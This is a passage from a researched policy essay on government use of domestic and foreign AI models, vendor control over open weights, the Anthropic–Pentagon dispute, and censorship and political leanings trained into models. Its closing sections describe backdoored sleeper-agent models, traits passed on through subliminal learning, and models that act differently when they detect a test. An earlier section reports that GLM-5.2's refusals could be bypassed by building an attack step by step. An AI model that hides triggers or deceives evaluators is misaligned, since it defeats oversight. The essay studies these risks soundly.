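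This is the comparison that France's pilot lacked, but it has weaknesses. eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026) notes that a blind preference shows which answer staff liked, not which was accurate, and that the agency had not published its sample size, mix of tasks or method for counting errors. The Japanese models will also run on a different cloud from the American ones, so a slow answer might be due to the model or to the hardware. The agency also has an interest in the outcome, because it wants government purchasing to create steady demand for Japanese AI.

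A planning document from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications calls for the Digital Agency to run several models, including domestic ones, in Gennai during fiscal 2026 and establish each one's strengths, weaknesses and bias towards particular values. The government would then work out criteria for choosing a model. The following year, it would develop a platform that can select among foreign and domestic models for each task and switch if a supplier fails or withdraws. The agency would examine domestic models for bias too, although it recommends them partly because it believes they respect Japanese culture and values.

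One Japanese model, PLaMo Translate, is already past the trial stage. Its developer and seller, Preferred Networks, says that Gennai has offered it since December 2025 to translate between Japanese and English, keeping the text within the Government Cloud. The company also says that it designed and trained the model entirely in Japan without relying on a foreign one. Fujitsu (2026), which sells Takane, reports that an unnamed central agency also tried that model in 2025 on public comments about proposed rules. Fujitsu says that Takane sorted the comments into support and opposition and summarised them, and that officials confirmed it was effective.

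France, Germany and Japan each use "open" to describe a different part of the stack. France opened its gateway software but not every model behind it, while Germany did the reverse with KIPITZ. In April 2026, Japan released part of Gennai's code, free of charge and for commercial use, so that local authorities could build the same environment, but they still have to find a model. A government can therefore announce an open-source AI system while its staff use a model whose weights it has never held.

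### National models and the work they do

Some governments have gone further and paid for models of their own. *Portugal Launches ‘Amália,’ an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese* (Jungco, 2026) reported Amália's launch in July 2026. Brazil has about twenty times as many people as Portugal, so a model that learns Portuguese from the internet will mostly learn the Brazilian variety, but officials in Lisbon need to write in the European one. That is a good reason to build a model, but the launch is not evidence that any ministry uses it.

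Switzerland's Apertus raises the same difficulty. Lu and colleagues, some of whom worked on it, state its purpose as serving the public interest and strengthening the country's digital sovereignty. The confirmed administrative use of an open-weight model in Switzerland is in Basel, where officials' text and translation tools run on Google's Gemma. One canton is weak evidence about the other twenty-five or the federal government, but it shows that a domestic public model does not automatically displace a foreign one, even for tasks like translation, where national models are supposed to have an advantage.

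Singapore has several models of its own. The government funded SEA-LION to cover languages that global models handle poorly, such as Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Tamil, and MERaLiON to work with speech. A smaller model, Phoenix, looks better suited to office work because its training material includes government policies and legal documents. But the only administrative application that Lu and colleagues describe in detail uses a purchased model. SkillsFuture Singapore, the state agency for adult training, analyses 30,000 customer cases each quarter with a model that answers from records kept in a private database of linked facts. Lu and colleagues report a 62.5-fold gain in speed and say that no citizen's information leaks to the provider, which they do not name. SEA-LION is also meant to serve more than Singapore's civil service, since most of its languages belong to neighbouring countries, so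 it could succeed even if no benefits office used it.

The United Arab Emirates shows a similar split. A state-backed institute there developed the Falcon models, but Singh and Sengupta report that the country partnered with Microsoft and the cloud company Core42 on its plan to become the first "fully AI-native government" by 2027. Falcon could still run on that cloud. The Indian government's programme supports Sarvam AI, which makes a national language model, and Bhashini, a platform that translates digital content and services for a multilingual population. Singh and Sengupta judge India to be stronger in data, computing and norms than in control over models.

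Domestic systems come closest to daily public work in translation, with Bhashini and PLaMo Translate. Translation suits them because it is a narrow task that rewards a good command of the national language, and an official who knows both languages can check the result. A general assistant also has to summarise, reason and write code, and in that role a domestic model has to compete against the best foreign models.

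### Whose models officials use

| System | Host | Model | Origin of the model | Reach | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIPITZ, Germany | Federal IT centre | Open-weight models | Probably mostly non-European | Not published | In use |
| Basel-Stadt's text tools | The canton | Gemma 4 | United States | Not published | In use |
| UMAI, Finland | Secure government environment | Not named | Not known | A limited group | Pilot |
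| Gennai chat, Japan | Government Cloud | Claude and Nova Lite | United States | Access for 100,000 in May 2026, 180,000 planned | Pilot |
| Gennai translation, Japan | Government Cloud | PLaMo Translate | Japan | Offered through Gennai | In use |
| Gennai's domestic trial | SAKURA Cloud | tsuzumi 2, Takane 32B, PLaMo 2.0 Prime | Japan, by the agency's classification | Digital Agency and several ministries | Test |
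| SkillsFuture Singapore | Controlled environment | Purchased, not named | Not known | 30,000 cases a quarter | In use |
| Amália, Portugal | Whoever runs it | Amália | National project | Administrative use not confirmed | Published |
| Apertus, Switzerland | Whoever runs it | Apertus | National project | Administrative use not confirmed | Published |
| SEA-LION, Singapore | Whoever runs it | SEA-LION | National project | Administrative use not confirmed | Published |

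Six of these systems are used for administrative work outside model tests. Basel's tools and Gennai's chat run on American models, and KIPITZ probably mostly does too. Only Gennai's translator is known to run on a model from its own country. The origin of the models in UMAI and at SkillsFuture is not public. The only Chinese chat models named are Basel's, which the canton has switched off. France, which has a French assistant, only partly fits this pattern.

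The table covers only a selection of governments. It omits the Netherlands, South Korea and China, and including China could change the picture considerably, because officials there can self-host leading open-weight models that are also domestic. The selection also depends on what governments choose to publish. Lu and colleagues note that states disclose purchases less often than national projects, citing a twelve-month agreement between Australia and OpenAI whose details are not public, so the true share of officials who work with American models may be higher than it appears in the table. The label "national project" does not establish a model's origin either, since many of the projects counted in Consensus Drift began with someone else's open weights.

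The cantonal government in Basel has its own copy of Gemma, an American model, whereas Japanese officials use Claude without their government having a copy. Gennai was still offering several versions of Claude in July, so the American restriction on two Anthropic models in June 2026 apparently did not affect the ones Japanese officials use.

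## What influence does a vendor lose when a government holds the weights?

When a government rents a model that runs on the vendor's machines, the vendor can withdraw the model, change it, forbid some uses, read the requests, and place filters around it. The vendor loses nearly all of these powers if the government hosts an open-weight model itself. If proprietary weights are moved to a national cloud, the vendor loses some of these powers, and the contract determines whether it keeps the rest.

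### Withdrawal, changes, reading and filters

A vendor can withdraw a rented model at short notice. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for everyone because it could not reliably comply with a restriction on foreign nationals, according to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). A developer cannot shut off weights it has already published. If the model runs on a national cloud, the vendor may be unable to switch it off remotely, but it can end the licence, and a state that kept running the weights would then be in breach.

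Vendors also revise their models, and a new version may summarise an appeal differently from the previous one. Some let customers stay on a fixed version. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, a page for developers, describes "snapshots" that keep a model's behaviour consistent, but customers can rent a snapshot only as long as the vendor offers it. Weights on a national cloud stay the same until someone installs an update, so the contract has to specify who approves updates. When a government hosts open weights itself, the vendor cannot decide when the model changes. Users would still be surprised if DINUM, a French directorate, moved its "openweight-medium" label to Gemma, but the directorate would be making that change, not the vendor.

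Self-hosting also prevents the vendor from seeing officials' requests. A national cloud has the same effect if the vendor has no access to the machines, although the cloud's operator may still have some access. Without seeing the requests, the vendor cannot check whether officials follow its usage policy, so it has to rely on the contract and on what it trained the model to refuse.

Many vendors also run separate programs that screen requests and replies. Hugging Face may have encountered such a filter in July 2026, when it tried to use Fable 5 to analyse a cyberattack on its own systems. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, the company's head of machine learning said the guardrails failed to identify its work as defensive. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai,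 and contained the attack. His account does not establish whether a separate filter or the model's own training caused the problem. A government that self-hosts avoids the vendor's separate filters, but refusals trained into the weights remain. On a national cloud, the filters may still apply, depending on the contract.

### "No usage policy to negotiate"

The vendor's remaining power is to decide what customers may use the model for, and this power is central to Grogan's argument that a government gains control by holding the weights. His main example is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. A government can run them on machines with no outside connection and fine-tune them on classified data. Grogan writes that it then has "no OpenAI relationship and no usage policy to negotiate". He concludes that conflicts over permitted uses do not arise when the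 government controls the weights.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) places the models under the Apache 2.0 licence and a "gpt-oss usage policy". OpenAI's *Usage Policy* is two sentences long, and its only obligation is to comply with all applicable law. A government has nothing to negotiate, because it accepts the policy by using the model, and OpenAI cannot enforce the policy by cutting off access. The policy would matter only to a government that broke the law, and the courts would probably be a bigger obstacle to that government than OpenAI.

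### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The American dispute that prompted Grogan's paper tests his argument well because it was about a usage policy. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the defence department, told its leaders to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It also ordered that, within 180 days, every contract for AI services include the phrase "any lawful use". OpenAI's two-sentence policy would nearly meet that standard.

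In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), refused to drop two exceptions to the permitted uses of its models, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He considered current models too unreliable for such weapons. He argued that the law had fallen behind on surveillance, because the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of a person's whole life. He also wrote that the department had threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to use an emergency production law to force it to remove the safeguards.

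Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", DW reported. He also said it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. But Amodei had cited a practice he believed was legal. If he was right, a contract for any lawful use would permit it, whatever the department intended at the time.

On 27 February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. A day later OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. According to Grogan, the agreement kept OpenAI's safety measures and ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, almost the same two uses. He infers that the government could accept the restrictions but not a vendor that could change or withdraw its service at its own discretion. Judge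 Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits in California, found a different motive. In August she ruled that the designation before her was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). If Lin was right, the episode is weaker evidence about usage policies than Grogan supposes, because a vendor that stayed quiet might have kept the same terms.

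The timing is also a problem for Grogan's argument. The department could have downloaded gpt-oss from August 2025 onward, yet it spent February fighting over Claude and then made a deal for OpenAI's services. This may be because the January memorandum says the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old" and sets a target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of public release. By that standard, gpt-oss was already out of date. The department could have used open weights to avoid the negotiation only if it had been willing to use an older model.

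In the second lawsuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one on 25 September to uphold a designation under a different statute, which covers the risk that a supplier may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training restrictions into it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

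By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov, its model for government customers, after deployment. The court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

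The majority's reasoning implies that a vendor's influence lies partly in the training, and that this influence remains when a government holds the weights. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to refuse some requests. Grogan mentions that OpenAI made "non-refusing" versions before release to find out what an attacker could do. A government with the weights could attempt the same, whereas a customer for proprietary weights would need the vendor's permission. Open weights therefore end the vendor's power to insist on its restrictions, but the government still has to remove the ones trained into the model.

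### Losing an outside check

A vendor can restrain a government by refusing its requests. The claim that ownership only moves control to insiders depends on vendors sometimes acting as a check, and Anthropic's refusal is evidence that they do. The refusal did not stop the department, which had an agreement with another supplier by the next day, and Amodei had offered to help with the handover. But it made the disagreement public and led to a legal fight in which the government had to defend its conduct before two courts. If the department had relied on gpt-oss alone, an order to compile profiles of citizens from purchased records would not have needed an outsider's consent, and the public might never have heard of it.

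Grogan replies that governments and democracies should settle such questions, not vendors. His point is stronger outside the United States. When an American company refuses a Japanese or French ministry, local voters cannot hold the company to account, and it has to obey its own government. A vendor's refusal is also an unreliable check, because the vendor must learn of the use and be willing to lose the business, which for Anthropic meant a $200 million contract.

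A government can also remove a vendor's check on its use of AI without holding the weights. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required national security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block or degrade an AI system their missions depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. A proprietary vendor that accepts those terms gives up most of the influence a developer gives up by publishing its weights. The memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance, but it makes commanders and agency heads, who all work within the executive branch, responsible for preventing it. It does not cover ordinary civil administration, where a benefits agency could still agree to a vendor's usage policy.

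### What the government still needs from others

A government that self-hosts a model still depends on outsiders in several ways, of which the licence is the least troublesome. Apache 2.0 grants permanent rights, so the developer can change the terms for the next version but not for a copy the government already has.

Chips are harder to replace, since the leading maker, Nvidia, is American. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push in Congress for stricter export controls. The concern is sales to China, not to European ministries, and the chips those ministries already own would keep working. But a government extending an assistant from ten thousand officials to a million has to buy or rent more chips, and American export rules can affect what is available.

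Security work also moves in-house. When someone discovers a new way to trick a rented model, the vendor can correct it for every customer at once. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but the government has to notice, test and install it. Securing an open model can take considerable work. The Manhattan Institute's policy paper *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites independent tests in which Chinese open-weight models were far easier to hijack than American ones. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that DoorDash, a delivery company that uses such models, told congressional investigators that it treats everything entering or leaving the model as untrusted, checks that nobody has altered the model's files, and relies on several overlapping safeguards. A ministry would need staff who can do the same.

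A government's most serious dependence is on the next model, because it cannot make anyone publish one. The French cloud company OVHcloud gave this as a reason for training its own models. Its chief executive, Octave Klaba, said in ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model*, "We cannot simply rely on the generosity of certain labs". He also said that training cost a twentieth of what it had three years earlier, so a company could now make models at a profit.

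OVHcloud trained its first model, Olala mini, entirely on European supercomputers and is publishing the weights under Apache 2.0. With 7 billion weights, it is about the size of the small models behind DINUM's first Albert and far smaller than gpt-oss-120b. It shows that a European company can train a small model, but it is far from replacing the large models that governments use for general assistants. A ministry that adopted Olala would also depend on OVHcloud choosing to release the next version openly.

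American open-weight releases are also hard to plan around. The Manhattan Institute describes them as voluntary and one-off, and says the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly for fear that rivals will use them to train copies. It proposes giving laboratories an antitrust exemption, so that they can cooperate on security, only if they release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule.

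### The American debate over open weights

In the second half of 2026, American politicians debated whether Americans should use Chinese open-weight models and, separately, whether the government should be able to stop a developer from releasing a model. The first debate followed Americans' adoption of these models. In August, 60 percent of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren takes that figure from a congressional report published in November, which warned that it could greatly understate actual use because it leaves out self-hosted models. The report also found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text through online services. Uren thinks the report is vague about specific security risks, but he praises its proposal that the United States build up its own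 open models.

The CHINA FIREWALL Act, introduced in October, would go further by banning Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stopping agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. An American agency could then not offer the Chinese models that DINUM offers on its gateway. The bill would not directly affect DINUM, and no American law can delete the copies that other governments hold.

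Controls on release would matter more to governments abroad. MeriTalk also describes the American AI Security Act, introduced in November, which would require developers to submit certain powerful models to the National Security Agency before releasing them. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators had already drafted a power to block unsafe models. If either measure covered open-weight models, Washington could delay or prevent the release of a successor to Gemma, which Basel's text tools use, or to gpt-oss, which DINUM suggests to most administrations. Supporters of review reasonably argue that nobody can recall dangerous weights after publication.

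Open releases also have strong support. In July, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter against premature restrictions, printed in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights save customers from depending on a single provider, and they concede "real and distinct risks". Another bill, described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. After the November elections gave Democrats both houses of Congress, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) described the scope and timing of any AI laws as uncertain.

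Governments abroad would still have other suppliers if American releases slowed. Chinese developers publish many of the leading open models, and Mistral released its Large 4 model for download in October, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). A ministry that distrusts how Chinese models are trained would then depend heavily on Mistral's willingness to keep publishing.

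## What stays in the weights from the developer and its training data?

A government that downloads a model gets everything the developer trained into it, including its refusals, its political leanings and the gaps in its answers. Evaluators who ran Chinese models on their own machines still found censorship. American and European models also have leanings, which a Western official may be slower to notice. Researchers know much less about how much this affects ordinary administrative work, because most tests use direct questions about politics.

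### How values get into a model

Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, a program adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word in a very large body of text. The model learns opinions as well as grammar, because knowing which side a writer is on makes the writer's next sentence easier to predict. The developer chooses and filters the sources, but governments can affect this stage without the developer's cooperation. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, note that decades of censorship have removed much discussion of protest from Chinese-language text, while the government's own positions appear in widely used training data. That may be why two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part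 case study on China’s media’*.

After pretraining, a model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, the developer trains it on example requests paired with good replies. If every example that mentions self-harm is paired with a vague phrase and a helpline, the model learns to reply the same way, even when a caseworker asks it to summarise a psychiatrist's letter.

In the next stage, preference training, reviewers see two replies to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score that predicts their choices. In the usual formula, if reply A scores *a* and reply B scores *b*, the probability that a reviewer prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The developer then adjusts the chat model so that its replies score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from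 the earlier version. Because the reviewers follow the developer's guidelines, a rule about avoiding distressing detail ends up spread across billions of the model's weights, and a ministry that dislikes the rule can't remove it by deleting a line of text.

Two findings suggest that training after pretraining matters a great deal. DeepSeek built its R1 model on V3, so the two share their pretraining. Yet V3 gave complete answers to 52% of sensitive questions in Chinese and R1 to only 30%, according to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall*. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models and found that most came out left of centre. Five models with only pretraining did not lean left, but their answers were so incoherent that he calls this part of the result inconclusive.

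At any of these stages, some of the training text may come from another model. Developers use this synthetic data because it costs far less than paying people to write examples, but it can carry a second company's choices into the weights.

### Censorship in downloaded Chinese models

Chinese developers have a legal reason to train political positions into their models. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before offering many such services to the public. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations each. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of them, with DeepSeek refusing about 36%, while no American model refused more than 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses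 were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu checked whether weaker technology or different training text could explain why Chinese models refused more often than American ones. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which weaker technology would not explain. Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the gap between Chinese and American developers. ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models. The version tested predates the 2023 rules, which might explain the result, but so might its academic origins. The study is observational, and Pan and Xu do not claim it proves that regulation caused the refusals.

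Self-hosting a model lets a government avoid an online service's separate filters, but does not by itself remove censorship in the weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, included some online services. It found that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned error codes to sensitive prompts, which suggests that something on the server blocked them before they reached the model.

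The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, downloads open weights and runs them on its own servers, as its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American reference models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that one model, V3.1, did so in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese responses, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. Because CAISI ran the weights itself, filters on DeepSeek's servers can't account for the difference.

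The ratio sounds more alarming than the rates, because even in Chinese, V3.1 repeated a party narrative in roughly one response out of eight, to questions that CAISI had chosen because they were sensitive. Language made a bigger difference in CAISI's next test, of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi aligned with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These figures cannot be compared with the earlier ones because CAISI had expanded its set of questions. On this evidence, a Spanish ministry working in Spanish would rarely encounter Kimi's censorship.

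CAISI is also part of a competing government. The commerce secretary introduced its DeepSeek results by claiming that "American AI dominates". Because the test counted only the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, it could not have detected a model that repeated Washington's. CAISI's published results for two newer models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, cover capability, cost or security but include no scores for political answers, so they do not show whether the censorship has weakened or spread.

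More recent comparisons by private organisations fill part of that gap. Vals AI, a company that tests models, asked Chinese, American, European and Korean models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China in several languages. It scored each response from −1 to +1 for what it calls pro-China lean. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) reports that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse official positions in a full answer, which is harder to notice than a refusal. DeepSeek's latest model still refuses often. Some Chinese models also criticise their government openly. For example, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. The scores depend on Vals AI's own viewpoint, since it judges what counts as positive about the Chinese government from "a Western liberal-democratic perspective".

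The German developer Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and found that they gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Aleph Alpha sells AI to European institutions, so it benefits if they distrust Chinese models.

### From political questions to office work

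Few officials will ask their assistant about Tiananmen Square. A French prefecture or a Swiss canton needs to know whether the training affects a briefing note or a translation, and there is less evidence on that. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, asked models about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in countries other than China. In CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, Kimi switched to the Chinese government's positions in about one in three answers on sensitive topics and DeepSeek in about one in four, sometimes without discussing the other country at all. If this holds for administrative use, a foreign ministry that asks for a note on minority rights in a third country could receive a paragraph on Chinese policy, though an official would probably notice.

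A smaller political bias would be easier to miss. Ozerov gave models routine tasks that touched on politics only in passing, and some inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. OpenAI's newest image model did too, so buying an American model does not guarantee that a government will avoid the problem. A statistics office that publishes a table of countries could repeat Beijing's position without anyone there choosing to.

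The setting also changes the results. Telling a model it was working inside a US company generally reduced the lean, so a system prompt that names the ministry might have some effect. Refusals and endorsements of official positions also typically fell when Vals AI ran Chinese models inside software for coding agents. This is mildly reassuring about DINUM's decision to recommend DeepSeek only for code, but Vals AI was still asking political questions and did not examine whether the code itself was affected. Models built for sorting and classification also assigned high probabilities to some pro-China statements. This matters because French administrations use the Albert gateway to sort texts, and a slanted classifier produces no written answer that an official could read and object to.

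Trained refusals stay in the weights, as political leanings do. Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 to refuse certain requests, and the downloaded model, running on CAISI's servers, refused most of 30 openly malicious cybersecurity requests. But it never refused in ten tasks that required it to build a working attack step by step, which suggests that the refusals depend more on how a request sounds than on what the work can do. Hugging Face successfully used the same model to study an attack on the company, which fits that pattern. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models, but the comparison is uneven because the American services were running with separate filters.

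In a benefits agency, the more likely problem is the model being too cautious about distressing details, and none of these evaluations measured how often that happens with real case files.

### American and European leanings

Researchers have found leanings in Western models when they looked for them. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) used an indirect method because models' answers to political questionnaires can change with the wording. Rozado's tests share this weakness. They instead asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, in up to six languages, without hinting that the subject was politics. In a new conversation, each model then rated how favourable its own description was on a five-point scale. The researchers tagged each person with the causes they were associated with and compared the average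 ratings for each cause.

The largest difference ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. American models also differed significantly among themselves on progressive values, with Google's Gemini far towards the progressive end. Teuken, a German model that its developers designed to reflect European values better than English-centred models, was a progressive outlier among all the models in French and Spanish.

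Buyl and colleagues deliberately avoid calling any position neutral. They also cannot separate the effects of training text, supported languages and moderation rules, and they queried the models in late 2024, so the results are weak evidence about any particular model in use now. But Teuken's developers replaced foreign values with ones they thought more suitable, so even a domestic model can have a position. The ideal of neutral competence requires that successive governments get the same service. If a ministry used Teuken to summarise public comments on a family-policy bill, a conservative government might reasonably doubt that it was getting the same service as its predecessor.

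The developer's country is also an unreliable guide to a model's politics. Thomson Reuters, working with Imperial College London, retrained Qwen models for legal work and compared them with competing models on a benchmark it calls political neutrality. The scores in *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) include the following, where higher means more neutral by the company's standard.

| Model | Developer's country | Score |
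|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | United States | 91.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 91.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | United States | 83.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | United States | 82.8 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | China | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | China | 51.5 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 33.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 31.3 |

Chinese models got the lowest scores, but GLM-5.2 scored higher than both Claude and GPT-5.4, and two Qwen models from the same company are 27 points apart. Thomson Reuters was promoting its own model, so that model's score of 97.3 deserves the most suspicion. It had less reason to flatter GLM-5.2, which it treats as a competitor. A ban on Chinese models, such as the one proposed in Congress for American agencies, would exclude a model that scored higher than two leading American ones. Gemma's score is useful to Basel and DINUM, but the benchmark can't replace a test on their own documents.

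### Values from another company's model

AgentPublic's Guillaume Tell, one of the two models for the early French assistant Albert, started from OpenHermes 2.5, a fine-tuned Mistral model. OpenHermes's pseudonymous developer, Teknium, describes its training set as about a million examples, most of them generated by OpenAI's GPT-4. So a model that France presented as sovereign had learned to answer questions largely by imitating an American one before DINUM added any training of its own. Nobody has published a test of whether GPT-4's political leanings carried over, but the model would at least have picked up GPT-4's habits of phrasing and caution.

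Chinese models may derive partly from American ones too. In congressional testimony, Mahmood describes a February 2026 memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of secretly training on the outputs of American models. Openly licensed Chinese models have also spread to other countries. According to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, Alibaba's Qwen was the base of 39% of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025. A ministry that downloads a model with a European name may therefore be getting one that Alibaba pretrained.

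Whether a model's political training passes to another model trained on its text is disputed. Developers call the first model the teacher and the second the student. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports that *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek's R1 when it runs locally, found that the censorship also passed to R1's students. CTGT, an American company, got the opposite result with a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Flash. It trained a student on V4 Flash's outputs and compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each pair matching a question about China with a similar one that did not mention China. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the teacher said there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the student said the evidence showed that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

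CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over. It also sells distilled models, so it gains if customers think the method is safe, although none of the models it sells derive from Chinese ones. The two results may be compatible. CTGT trained its student model to reason about finance, and if the training text contained few political answers, the student had little censorship to learn. DeepSeek distilled R1 into existing Llama and Qwen models, and the Qwen-based ones could have got some of their censorship from Alibaba, which developed Qwen.

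*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) shows that a government cannot always solve the problem by reading the synthetic examples and removing the political ones. The researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then trained a student model on the rest. The student never saw the word "owl" in this training, but it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Traits, including a tendency to give harmful answers, also passed through computer code and written-out reasoning.

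The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same original model, and mostly disappeared when they came from different ones. The researchers also give a mathematical argument for this. If two models start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher's output, on any subject, cannot move the student's weights away from the teacher's and will usually move them closer. The teacher's numbers look meaningless to a reader, but they depend on all of its weights, including the ones that changed when it was trained to prefer owls.

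This risk is lower for Guillaume Tell, because GPT-4 and Mistral's model did not share a starting point. Anything it picked up from GPT-4 probably came through the visible content of the examples, which a careful reader could have checked. The risk is higher if a department saves money by using one version of Gemma to write training examples for another copy of Gemma. Screening those examples for political content might not stop them from passing on a leaning. However, the experiments used simple, deliberately created traits, and nobody has shown a party line or a bias against benefit claimants passing between released models in this way.

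### Behaviour that a developer has hidden

Officials can find the leanings described so far by asking the model enough questions. But a developer could in principle train a model to behave normally in almost every situation and differently in a rare one that ordinary testing would miss. American officials worry that Chinese models have hidden behavior of this kind that would leak users' information. According to Semafor, nobody has produced solid evidence of this.

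The worry has a basis in laboratory work. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) built hidden behaviour into models and then tried to remove it with standard safety training. The behaviour survived, and was most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers trained a model on cases where they had provoked the bad behaviour, it sometimes learned to recognise its trigger more precisely, and so looked safer than it was. A government that fine-tunes a downloaded model on a few thousand well-written summaries should therefore not assume that this removes any hidden behaviour.

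Inspecting the weights is more promising, but a government can do this only if it has them. In a follow-up, Anthropic's researchers applied a simple statistical test to the models' internal calculations and could tell with high accuracy when a model was about to misbehave, without knowing the trigger in advance. They cautioned that the method might work less well on models that had acquired hidden behaviour in some other way. Its success on models the researchers made for the experiment is therefore not enough to certify a model downloaded from Hugging Face.

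The absence of a known case is somewhat reassuring, since many people have studied the popular open models, but it is weak evidence about any one model because testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs. Ozerov also reports that when Vals AI forced models to answer yes or no, the models more often reasoned about what response the test expected. A model that detects it is being tested may answer an evaluator differently than it would answer a caseworker.

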